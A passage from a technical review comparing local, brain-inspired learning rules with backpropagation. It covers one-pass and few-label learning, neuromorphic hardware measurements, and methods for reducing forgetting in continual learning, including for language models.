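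CLAPP also needs a brief memory of the previous prediction. Illing and colleagues note that dendritic activity can last 50 to 100 milliseconds, which might be long enough to connect one moment with the next. Activity in the cell body lasts only 2 to 10 milliseconds.

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation have a different kind of delay, a settling phase, which Illing and colleagues consider unsuitable for inputs that vary quickly. If a camera delivers 30 images a second and the network needs 60 settling steps per image, it has about half a millisecond for each step. If the image changes before settling finishes, the errors partly reflect the previous image. The sparse coding networks in Safa's survey also repeat an inner loop for every input, even when they see that input only once.

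Analogue circuits that settle physically might be fast enough to keep up with a real-time stream. SoftHebb, CLAPP and latent predictive learning don't need to settle because they learn from ordinary forward activity.

### Measurements on chips

Neuromorphic chips keep memory close to computation and often communicate by spikes, so they suit rules that need little distant information. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) tested such a rule on Intel's experimental neuromorphic chip. The rule learns online, but from labelled data. At each step, the model predicts the class of a new example and then updates using the correct label, without storing past examples.

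The comparison systems ran on Orin, a line of Nvidia processors for robots and other small devices. The table shows Loihi 2's advantage per learning step and how much lower its accuracy was after 25 examples per class.

| Method on the Orin graphics processor | Latency on Loihi 2 | Energy on Loihi 2 | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate | 6.5 times lower | 403 times lower | 6.2 points |
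| Replay, the closest in accuracy | 7.3 times lower | 341 times lower | 0.8 points |

Streaming linear discriminant analysis keeps running statistics for each class and does not train a deep network by backpropagation. The table therefore compares complete systems, with different algorithms on different hardware, and does not measure the benefit of a local rule alone. The comparison also puts graphics processors at a disadvantage, because they are efficient with large batches. When examples arrive one at a time, most of the delay comes from launching each operation rather than from the arithmetic.

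Loihi 2's advantage over an ordinary processor is much smaller for speed than for energy. In another comparison in the same paper, its latency was 1.6 times lower than that of Orin's central processor, and its energy use was 70 times lower. Compared with Orin's graphics processor, its latency was 4.2 times lower and its energy use 183 times lower. For a battery-powered device, the energy saving may matter more than the speed.

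*Toward all-optical unsupervised Hebbian learning in deep photonic neuromorphic networks* (2026) describes light-based hardware that learns without labels. The light signals on either side of a connection determine how its weight changes. The experimenters first calculated the weights with a model of the device, then let the hardware learn online. The online weights were more distorted and less uniform than the calculated ones because small imperfections accumulated. The laser's power fluctuated by about 0.02 decibels, or 0.5%, and the components that set the light level were repeatable only to about 0.1 decibels, or 2%. Because each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates, an online learner has to tolerate errors that would hardly matter in a single calculation. The demonstration shows that such learning is feasible, but not that it retains old knowledge.

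### No experiment combines all three

| System | Labels while learning features | Data and passes | Retention tested | Time per update measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | No | Fixed dataset, one pass per layer | No | No |
| CLAPP | No | Patches in order, 300 passes | No | No |
| Latent predictive learning | No | Pairs of related images, 800 passes | No | No |
| STAM | No | New classes in phases, one pass | Yes | No |
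| Feedback-Hebbian network | Yes | Two associations in sequence, ten rounds each | Yes | No |
| Loihi 2 system | Yes | One example at a time | Only through overall accuracy | Yes |

None of these works demonstrates all three abilities. STAM is the clearest example of retention in an unlabelled stream seen once, but Smith and colleagues did not measure whether it could keep up with live input, such as a camera feed. The Loihi 2 system was timed, but it needs a label for every example.

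Safa describes a drone system that learns to encode camera images while flying through a warehouse, without labels or earlier training. It corrects its map by using the codes to recognise places it has already visited. To avoid overlearning a view that hardly changes, it updates its weights only when it reconstructs the current image less well than the previous one. Its maps were as good as or better than those made by established methods. This is good evidence that unlabelled local learning can be useful when images arrive in the order a robot sees them, though map quality does not directly measure how long each update takes or how well the old codes last.

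## Do other local rules need fewer examples?

In small networks, predictive coding can lower its error in fewer updates than backpropagation, and researchers often describe other local rules as data-efficient too. "Data-efficient" can mean needing fewer labels, fewer passes over the same data, or fewer examples overall. A network that trains on 40,000 unlabelled photographs and then learns to classify them from 400 labels needs few labels but many examples.

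SoftHebb needs only one pass through the training data for each hidden layer. Journé and colleagues got very similar results when they trained all the hidden layers at the same time, so a single pass can be enough for all of them. The classifier on top, which learns from labels, still needs many passes, up to 200 on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Few labels, many unlabelled images

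Lagani, Falchi and colleagues (2021), in *Hebbian Semi-Supervised Learning in a Sample Efficiency Setting*, pretrained five hidden layers on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images without using the labels. Their rule, Hebbian principal component analysis (HPCA), extends Oja's rule to a whole layer:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,f(y_i)\left(x - \sum_{j=1}^{i} f(y_j)\,w_j\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the summed input to neuron $i$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. The sum reconstructs the input from the patterns that neurons 1 to $i$ have stored. Each neuron learns from what the reconstruction leaves out, so the neurons in a layer learn different features.

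A classifier then learned from a small labelled fraction of the images. The hidden layers stayed frozen in one version, and backpropagation fine-tuned them in another. Lagani, Falchi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Hebbian Learning in a Semi-Supervised Setting*, also tried a soft winner-take-all rule with fine-tuning.

One of the two baseline networks learned by backpropagation from the labelled images alone. The other first learned to compress and reconstruct all the images, as a variational autoencoder (VAE), and then had the same fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

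| Labelled images | Backpropagation, labels only | VAE, fine-tuned | HPCA, frozen | HPCA, fine-tuned | Soft winner-take-all, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (1%) | 35.2 | 22.5 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 30.2 |
| 2,000 (5%) | 50.4 | 32.8 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 48.4 |
| 4,000 (10%) | 57.3 | 45.7 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 58.0 |
| 10,000 (25%) | 68.0 | 68.7 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
| 40,000 (100%) | 84.7 | 85.2 | 61.2 | 84.4 | 85.4 |

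With 400 labels, the frozen HPCA features beat backpropagation by about 3 percentage points. They were already behind at 2,000 labels, and with all the labels they trailed by more than 23 points. Frozen features can't improve with more labels, and the deeper HPCA layers add little. With all the labels, a classifier on the second hidden layer scored 65.9%, and one on the fifth scored 61.2%. In the backpropagation network, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 84.7% between the same two layers.

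Fine-tuning closes most of the gap, but it runs backpropagation through every layer. With 25% of the labels, the soft winner-take-all rule keeps a small lead. It did not keep that lead on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With the same share of labels, the right class was among the network's top five answers for 25.0% of images with the soft winner-take-all rule and 37.9% with the VAE.

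### Is the low-label advantage due to the Hebbian rule?

At the 1% level, the Hebbian network had seen 40,000 images and the network trained on labels alone had seen 400. The extra images could explain the whole difference. The VAE is meant to control for this, since it saw the same images, but it is a poor control because with 400 labels it did almost 13 points worse than no pretraining.

Training may also have been too short. Twenty passes through 400 images in batches of 64 come to about 140 weight updates, which is very few for a network starting from random weights, although Lagani and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that their models had converged by then. They searched for good settings for each method, which is fair to all of them, but they also chose the stopping point using 10,000 labelled validation images, which someone with only 400 labels could not do.

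A better baseline would be a modern self-supervised method. SimCLR uses backpropagation to train a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) reports 90.1% on CIFAR-10 from frozen SimCLR features with about 4% of the labels. HPCA with fine-tuning reached 51.3% with that share of the labels. The 39-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rules, because the networks differ and the SimCLR figure measures accuracy on images from the unlabelled pool instead of a separate test set. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that local rules have an advantage when labels are few.

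*EventCLR* (2026), which applies a contrastive method to spiking networks, found that pretraining on unlabelled data helps most when labels are scarce. Raising the number of unlabelled recordings of digits from 10,000 to 60,000 added 2.0 points with 10 labelled examples per class and 0.8 points with 50. The Hebbian results show the same pattern, which probably comes more from the unlabelled data than from the learning rule.

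Hebbian training is now fast enough to test on large datasets. Lagani, Gennaro and Amato (2022), in *FastHebb*, made it up to 50 times faster and ran it on ImageNet. Accuracy is the larger problem on that dataset. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) lists 19.4% for the FastHebb version of HPCA and 56.6% for backpropagation in the same network. Hebbian training makes more sense where labels are expensive, and *Biologically-inspired Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation for Biomedical Imaging* (2024) extends it to marking out structures in biomedical images.

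### Memories from a single exposure

Some biological learning needs only one example. When a mouse runs along a track, input from the entorhinal cortex can trigger a long electrical event, called a plateau potential, in a neuron of the hippocampus. After a single plateau potential, the neuron responds to the place the mouse was passing within a few seconds before or after the event. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity. It isn't Hebbian, because the receiving neuron does not have to fire.

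Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, reduce the process to weights that are either 0 or 1. When a neuron has a plateau potential, there is a 50% chance that its weights from active inputs change:

$$w_i \leftarrow 1 - w_i \quad \text{if } x_i = 1$$

Wu and Maass's network has 25,000 input neurons and 39,000 memory neurons. Each item activates about 125 inputs, and a random 0.5% of the memory neurons have a plateau potential while the item is present. Each memory neuron connects to 60% of the inputs, so it receives about 75 of the active ones. If those 75 weights all flip from 0 to 1, the item then gives the neuron a total input of 75. With a third of the item missing, the total is still 50, while an unrelated item gives almost nothing. Unrelated items produce larger totals as the memory fills, but Wu and Maass found that the totals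 for stored and unrelated items remained separate even with 30,000 items, each shown once.

Wu and Maass also added feedback connections that learned in one step by a Hebbian rule and could fill in the missing part of an item. After 10,000 items, the network reconstructed the first 100 about as well as the last 100. Random plateau potentials spread the memories evenly over the neurons, which limits overwriting. A single neuron lacks this protection, and *The calcitron* describes how a second plateau potential at a nearby place erases the neuron's first memory by moving its preferred location.

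This is impressive storage, but Wu and Maass did not compare it with backpropagation. They compared it with fixed random connections, which tolerated hardly any missing input, and with a Hopfield network with finely graded weights, which did about as well. The model also doesn't have to learn how to turn a photograph into a sparse code, because items arrive already coded, mostly with very little overlap. Wu and Maass also tuned the firing threshold for recall.

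Recall is also a different task from classification. A classifier usually has to treat similar things alike, but under some settings the model pushes similar memories apart. When plateau potentials were four times as common as in the standard model, two items that shared 40% of their active inputs ended up with memory traces that overlapped less than those of unrelated items. If both items trigger a plateau potential in the same neuron, their shared connections can switch on for the first and off again for the second, so the neuron responds to neither. Human memory shows a similar effect, which helps people tell similar events apart.

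### Why copying is faster than generalising

A nearest-prototype classifier is a small example of the trade-off. It stores one point, or prototype, for each class and assigns a new item to the class of the nearest prototype. It learns by the winner-take-all update, except that the label determines which prototype is updated. With a learning rate of 1, that prototype becomes a copy of the latest example, so one example per class is enough to start classifying.

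Suppose the inputs are a shape, 0 for cups and 1 for bowls, and a brightness from 0 to 10 that has nothing to do with the class. The classifier stores one cup at (0, 2) and one bowl at (1, 8). A new cup arrives at (0, 7). Its squared distance is 25 from the stored cup and 2 from the stored bowl, so the classifier labels it a bowl. With many examples and a learning rate that averages them, both prototypes settle at a brightness of about 5. The squared distances are then about 4 and 5, so the classifier correctly labels it a cup.

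One cup and one bowl would have been enough if earlier training had taught the system to ignore brightness. For some classes, averaging never helps. If one class contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), both prototypes end at (0.5, 0.5). Storing every example separately would fix this, but the memory would keep growing. A trained hidden layer can instead learn a feature that separates the classes.

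Fast storage therefore works best on top of good features. In *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization* (2018), backpropagation trained a network on handwritten characters while a Hebbian rule wrote hidden activity directly into the output weights for new classes. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network learned no faster with the Hebbian rule than with an ordinary output layer. Once there were more than about 80 classes, it needed noticeably less data with the Hebbian rule.

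### Household objects in three dimensions

Monty, a system built by the Thousand Brains Project, stores examples quickly but relies on built-in geometry to generalise. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator (*Thousand-Brains Systems*, 2025). Its sensor covers a small patch of an object at a time. During learning, the sensor scans the surface, and Monty stores the position, surface orientation and colour of each new point in a three-dimensional model of that object. Leadholm and colleagues call this binding of features to locations the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning.

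Monty recognises an object by moving the sensor and keeping a score for each combination of object, orientation and position. A stored point that matches what the sensor finds raises the score, and a surface pointing the wrong way lowers it. The comparison model was a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network trained by backpropagation. All the tests used orientations that were not in the training data.

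| System | Training exposure | Accuracy on new orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | One view of each object | About 50% |
| Vision transformer from scratch | One view of each object, 75 passes | About 30% |
| Monty | Eight views of each object | 88% |
| Vision transformer from scratch | A single pass | Never far above chance (1.3%) |
| Vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images | Fine-tuned on the same views as Monty | Similar to Monty |

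Even the pretrained network was poor at estimating an object's orientation from few views. Leadholm and colleagues tuned the transformers' learning rates and stopping points, and gave them depth information and orientation labels, so the transformers were not simply a weak baseline.

But one view gives a transformer a single picture, whereas it gives Monty a series of close-up measurements from a moving sensor. Monty also receives the exact distance moved, the direction of the surface and its curvature. While learning, it uses the object's true orientation to fit each view into the same three-dimensional model. It can then calculate how an object would look when turned, which a transformer has to learn from pictures of 77 objects. The transformers also trained without the artificially altered images that usually help when data is scarce.

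Training a network by backpropagation on the same three-dimensional points would show how much the storage rule contributes. Without that test, Monty's geometry is at least as likely an explanation as its Hebbian learning. In a separate test with sensor noise and new orientations, Monty recognised 88.1% of objects after 14 views. It still recognised 73.1% when every surface appeared the same blue, so it was relying mostly on shape, as its designers intended.

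Training Monty took about 528 million times less computation than training the pretrained transformer. That figure counts all the pretraining toward one task with 77 objects, though the same pretrained network could be used for many others. Recognition also takes more computation as Monty learns more objects. Leadholm and colleagues tested isolated objects and supplied their names and orientations during learning, so the results don't show whether the advantage would hold with thousands of objects, cluttered scenes or no labels.

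Monty's accuracy fell only slightly when it learned the objects one at a time, while the pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects. Leadholm and colleagues attribute this to local learning. However, the label selects a separate model for each object, which gives the same protection against forgetting as the class templates in RECAP.

### What children and animals start with

Children can learn to recognise a new animal from one picture, and their brains probably do not use backpropagation. Their efficiency may not come from a local rule, however, because an artificial network usually starts from random weights and a child does not. Evolution has shaped the senses, the wiring of the brain and many early behaviours. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn how from scratch. It is unclear how much human learning depends on this inheritance, but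 some of the training effectively took place over many generations before the child was born.

Children also see far more than the labelled examples they are given. A child who shifts their gaze once per second for 12 waking hours a day would take in nearly 16 million views in a year, slightly more than the number of images used to pretrain the transformer in Monty's test. The comparison is rough because many of those views are nearly identical, but it suggests that a child who learns an animal's name from one picture has needed one label after a great deal of unlabelled experience. Language is harder to explain this way because, as Leadholm and colleagues point out, leading language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters.

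Animals also choose much of what they see. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around while it pulled another in a small carriage, so that both had similar visual experience. The kitten that rode in the carriage did not develop normal visually guided behaviour. Both kittens presumably had the same learning rules, but only one could connect what it saw with its own movements.

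## Can backpropagation also learn continually?

Without protection, a network trained by backpropagation forgets what it learned earlier, often completely. Researchers have many ways to reduce this forgetting, which weakens the argument for local rules. With stored examples and extra networks, image classifiers trained by backpropagation can learn 100 classes in stages and keep most of them. Several newer methods for language models reduce forgetting without replaying old data.

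### Image classifiers and the memory they need

*Grow, Assess, Compress* (2026) tested class-incremental learning on ImageNet-100, a set of full-size photographs in 100 classes, adding ten new classes at each of ten stages. The memory column below counts four bytes per weight and one byte per colour value in each stored image. For EWC, it also includes each weight's old value and importance.

| Method | Stored images | Memory | Final accuracy |
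|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 45 MB | 9.3% |
| EWC | 0 | 134 MB | 10.9% |
| Replay | 2,000 | 346 MB | 42.6% |
| FOSTER | 2,000 | 346 MB | 60.8% |
| Replay | 4,671 | 748 MB | 53.6% |
| DER | 2,000 | 748 MB | 67.0% |
| GRACE | 2,000 | 614 MB | 66.8% |
| GRACE | 2,890 | 748 MB | 69.2% |

EWC barely helps here, as on Split-MNIST. The more successful methods all combine replay with some change to the network. DER trains a new network at each stage and freezes the old ones. Unlike the separate networks in the Split-MNIST comparison, it doesn't need the task's identity, because one classifier uses the features of all ten networks. FOSTER adds a second network at each stage and then compresses the two into one. GRACE, the method the paper introduces, adds a network only when the existing ones lack capacity, and sometimes merges two by training one to imitate both.

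The most memory-efficient method depends on the size of the images. With 748 MB, replay was well behind DER on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100's smaller images, learned in 20 stages, replay scored 60.8% and DER 56.9% when both had the same memory. Replay could then store 13,466 images, or 27% of the training set, because each extra network in DER takes the space of about 600 images. GRACE reached 65.2%.

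Pretraining raises these figures further. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of photographs. With that network, the paper's own method averaged 94.3% on CIFAR-100 in ten stages while storing about 18 reference points per class, and FOSTER averaged 89.9%. FOSTER averaged 66.9% when *Grow, Assess, Compress* trained a small network from scratch. The pretrained network is also far larger, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the 23-point difference, but the network had probably learned much of what it needed to recognise the "new" classes before the test began.

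### When storage is cheap

Most of these comparisons limit replay to 20 images per class. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, consider this limit unrealistic because a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight graphics processors can cost over $30 an hour. A terabyte would hold more than six million uncompressed ImageNet photographs. With more stored examples, replay outperformed more elaborate methods in their experiments and took much less computation to train.

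A large replay store makes the test less like continual learning, though. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) used a stream with only 100 training images per class. Enlarging the store about tenfold, to 80 images, raised the network's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.2%, close to the roughly 90% it reached when it trained on the same images in shuffled order. The paper argues that replay with a store this large is close to ordinary shuffled training.

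Cho and colleagues also found that networks that stored many past examples learned new classes less well. If a network has stored everything from nine equal tasks and starts a tenth, only a tenth of its training examples are new. It already fits the other nine-tenths, so they contribute little to the gradient except to hold the weights in place. Resetting all the weights before each task restored the ability to learn, but the network then had to relearn everything. Their method instead resets only the weights that contribute least to learning, and averages the weights over the course of training to keep old knowledge stable. It used a quarter to a third of the computation of the leading methods.

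### Networks that stop learning

Networks trained without a store of old examples can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The networks didn't have to remember earlier pairs, but their accuracy on the current pair still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

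One cause is that rectified units can stop learning. If a unit outputs zero for every example, its slope $\sigma'(z)$ is always zero. In the backpropagation formulas, this makes its error $\delta$ zero, so its incoming weights never change again. As this happens to more units, fewer remain to learn the next task. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful hidden units with new random ones.

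Local rules don't automatically avoid this problem. The simple Hebbian update is also zero for a unit that never responds, and the elastic networks with local updates gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks too. In the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen notes that normalising each layer's activity and steadily shrinking the weights, both common techniques, greatly reduce this loss of plasticity. Some researchers also attribute the loss to the abrupt task changes in these experiments, and expect networks to stay plastic if the data changes gradually.

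### Temporary forgetting

While a network learns a new task with replay, its accuracy on old tasks can collapse and then recover by the end of training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named this the *stability gap* in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. Earlier researchers missed it because they tested old tasks only after training on a new task had finished. The gap remains even when the network trains on all the old data throughout.

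The two-input network that forgot under the delta rule shows why. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and must now also output 0 for the input (1, 0). Suppose it trains on both examples at every step. At first the output for (1, 1) is correct, so only the new example changes the weights, lowering the first one. The output for (1, 1) is then too low, and correcting this error gradually raises the second weight. With small steps, the output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to about 0.86 before it returns to 1, and the weights end at (0, 1). If the weights had moved there in a straight line, their sum would have stayed at 1 and the output for (1, 1) would not have changed.

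Larger networks behave similarly. In a 2026 lecture, van de Ven described image classifiers for which there was a straight path with no forgetting, but gradient descent did not follow it. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the gap in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their program had to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The three tasks had the same physics, but each applied a different random rotation to the four numbers describing the cart and pole.

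Pusch and colleagues kept full access to all the tasks and drew equal amounts of data from each. Performance on old tasks still dropped sharply with all four learning algorithms they tried, then usually recovered at least partly. Along the straight path, performance stayed high for two of the algorithms but dropped for the other two, so a better path is not always straight.

The delta rule in the small example is local, so a local rule does not prevent the stability gap. It is unknown whether people also have the gap, a question raised by work with KU Leuven in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which the University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) describes. Van de Ven's lecture outlines an experiment in which people would learn one task, then practise it together with a second, and take a test on the first soon after the second begins. He also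 points out that even a brief failure in a machine matters in safety-critical uses, especially if an attacker can influence the training data.

### Reinforcement learning without a store

Pusch and colleagues' programs learned from stored experience, as most deep reinforcement learning programs do. In streaming deep reinforcement learning, a network uses each experience once and then discards it. Until recently, such networks learned poorly or became unstable, but in 2024 Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood showed that they could work well with backpropagation.

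Their methods combine an eligibility trace with a prediction error. Suppose that a network with weights $w$ predicts the future reward $V(s)$ from a situation $s$. After receiving the reward $r$ and reaching the situation $s'$, it updates as follows:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad e \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e + \nabla_w V(s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\, e$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, $\lambda$ controls how fast the trace $e$ fades, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The trace lets a reward also change the predictions for situations several steps earlier.

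A single update can easily overshoot. If a network has one weight, the gradient of its prediction is 10 and the learning rate is 0.2, the first update changes the prediction by $0.2 \times 10^2 \times \delta$, which is 20 times the error $\delta$. Large batches of stored data average out some of these jumps, but a streaming learner has no batch to average over. Elsayed and colleagues estimated when an update would overshoot and made it smaller. They also normalised the inputs, the rewards and the activity of each layer, and started with most weights at zero. On simulated robots and video games, their methods often did about as well as established methods that use stored data.

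Backpropagation can therefore learn online from one experience at a time, without storing any. But these tests mostly trained a new network for each robot or game, so they provide little evidence of whether a network trained this way would retain one game after learning another.

### Updating a few memory slots

Language models usually learn in several stages and then keep their weights fixed. Further training, called fine-tuning, can add knowledge but often damages older abilities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by changing very few weights at a time. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. For each token (a word or part of a word), each of the layer's four lookup units finds the 32 slots that best match the current activity and combines their contents.

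Fine-tuning every slot that the new data used still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot $i$ a score borrowed from document search:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

The first factor is the slot's share of all lookups in the current batch. In the second factor, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, which are sampled from general text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot used in all of them scores zero, however often the current batch uses it. A slot that receives only 0.1% of the current lookups but was used in nine background batches scores about 0.0046. Backpropagation then updates only the slots with the highest scores.

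Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting by the relative drop in the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of questions. Full fine-tuning lowered that score by 89%, and LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices, lowered it by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning lowered it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. This method used a simpler optimiser than the other two, which accounts for some of the difference, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

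Later tests found a similar benefit but less learning. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues added memory layers to an existing half-billion-parameter model and trained it on medical exam questions. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of older abilities stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised exam accuracy more but caused more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports rapid learning with little forgetting on trivia questions, whereas full fine-tuning produced little learning on those questions and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

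The mechanism uses backpropagation to compute every change, but it resembles the sparse codes in brain-inspired networks because both direct new learning to units rarely used for old knowledge.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The usual way to teach a language model a skill is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a robot task and, using a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on benchmarks of earlier abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often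 lowered them sharply.

They found that forgetting depended mainly on how far training had moved the model's answers *on the new task* from its original ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ and $\pi(y|x)$ is the new one:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

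A small digit-recognition test shows how the two methods differ. The network is given a picture of a digit, and any answer that matches it in being even or odd counts as correct. Suppose the network's probabilities for a picture of a 4 start as shown in the first row below. Rewarding every even answer raises the probabilities of "4" and "8" together, while training on examples that always answer "8" pushes the network away from an answer that was already correct.

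| | "4" | "8" | Odd digits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After rewarding any even answer | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| After copying "8" | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.72 |

Both trained versions are correct 98% of the time, but the second has changed far more. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with this task, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much a network forgot about clothing images, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models. When the researchers chose supervised labels as close as possible to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers the model learns from, which tend to be close to its original ones.

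*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple linear classifier. Even correct examples can disturb old answers if the classifier also has to copy an arbitrary preference among equally good answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised training on answers the model had written only at the start caused severe forgetting, while training on answers regenerated from time to time caused little or none.

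Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, and it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. A model is unlikely to guess a fact it wasn't trained on. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second copy of the model that is given an example answer in its input. The first copy answers without the example, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the second. One model trained this way learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. The method also taught new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) combines the idea with rewards and reports a better balance of learning and forgetting on programming problems than a standard reinforcement learning method.

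### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose a more radical change to the model. In an ordinary Transformer, the activity that represents the current text changes with every token, but the weights don't change at all after training. Their design, Hope, adds levels in between. It passes each token through a chain of blocks whose weights keep changing while the model reads, each at its own rate:

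$$y_t = \text{MLP}^{(f_k)}\!\left(\cdots\text{MLP}^{(f_1)}(o_t)\right)$$

Here $o_t$ is the processed token and each MLP is a small network that updates at frequency $f$. One block might update every 512 tokens and the next every 2,048. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones retain what they learn for longer. This is close to the theory of fast and slow memory in the brain, but the updates still use gradients.

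Behrouz and colleagues converted existing language models to this design and had them learn text categories, such as types of customer question, one group at a time. Hope was more accurate than both EWC and the original model with examples in its input. In another test, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. The ordinary model did well with either language alone but much worse when given both in sequence. Hope with three added levels almost matched the ordinary model's single-language results. However, the sequence had only two languages, and Hope uses more memory.

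### Context, notes and weights

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. A model can learn a new task from examples in the window without any change to its weights, but it loses what it learned when the text leaves the window. Many systems therefore save notes, or search a collection of documents and put relevant passages in the window. A saved note can't overwrite knowledge in the weights, and people can inspect or delete it.

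Lampinen points out that a model can fit only a limited number of notes into its context, and the translation test suggests that material within the context can interfere as well. He also sees the sharp boundary between context and weights as artificial. In animals, synapses change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no comparable gap between short-term and long-term learning. Hope partly removes the boundary, and self-distillation moves knowledge from the context into the weights by training a model to answer without an example as it would with one.

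### How serious is forgetting in practice?

Lampinen argues that research on continual learning exaggerated catastrophic forgetting by studying small networks trained from scratch. Language models are trained in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. Larger models forget less, partly because the gradients of different tasks overlap less in wide networks. Pretrained models forget less than untrained ones, and this benefit grows with model size. Depth can also help. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* found that forgetting of the first task after training on the second fell steadily as networks grew from one hidden layer to nine.

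The fine-tuning experiments show that scale and pretraining alone do not prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues used an extensively pretrained model with more than a billion parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 facts still ruined its performance on other questions. The test was harsh because each batch contained one fact in many wordings. Developers normally mix their data, limit how far the model can move from its earlier version, and check old abilities after each stage. Their success shows that they can manage forgetting, but it does not show that forgetting is rare.

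Some forgetting may be useful. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that networks forget during ordinary training on shuffled data, and that a moderate amount of forgetting makes learning more efficient. A network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more.

Deployed models rarely keep learning from use, but this doesn't show how much they would forget if they did. Behrouz and colleagues describe them as largely static, and compare them to people with a form of amnesia who cannot form new long-term memories. One could argue against Lampinen that models would keep learning if forgetting were a minor problem. But according to Lampinen's essay, companies may avoid frequent weight updates even if the learning methods are good enough, because the updates are expensive and technically awkward, especially if each user needs a different version.

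Lampinen thinks the larger weakness now is in building on earlier learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as this experience should allow. A learning rule that only prevented forgetting, whether local or not, wouldn't solve that problem.

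## How do local rules score against backpropagation on standard benchmarks?

Backpropagation still beats local rules in most benchmark comparisons, but its lead ranges from almost nothing to more than 45 percentage points, depending on the rule and the dataset. In these tests, researchers usually train the network on shuffled images, making many passes through the data without changing the task.

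### Three image datasets

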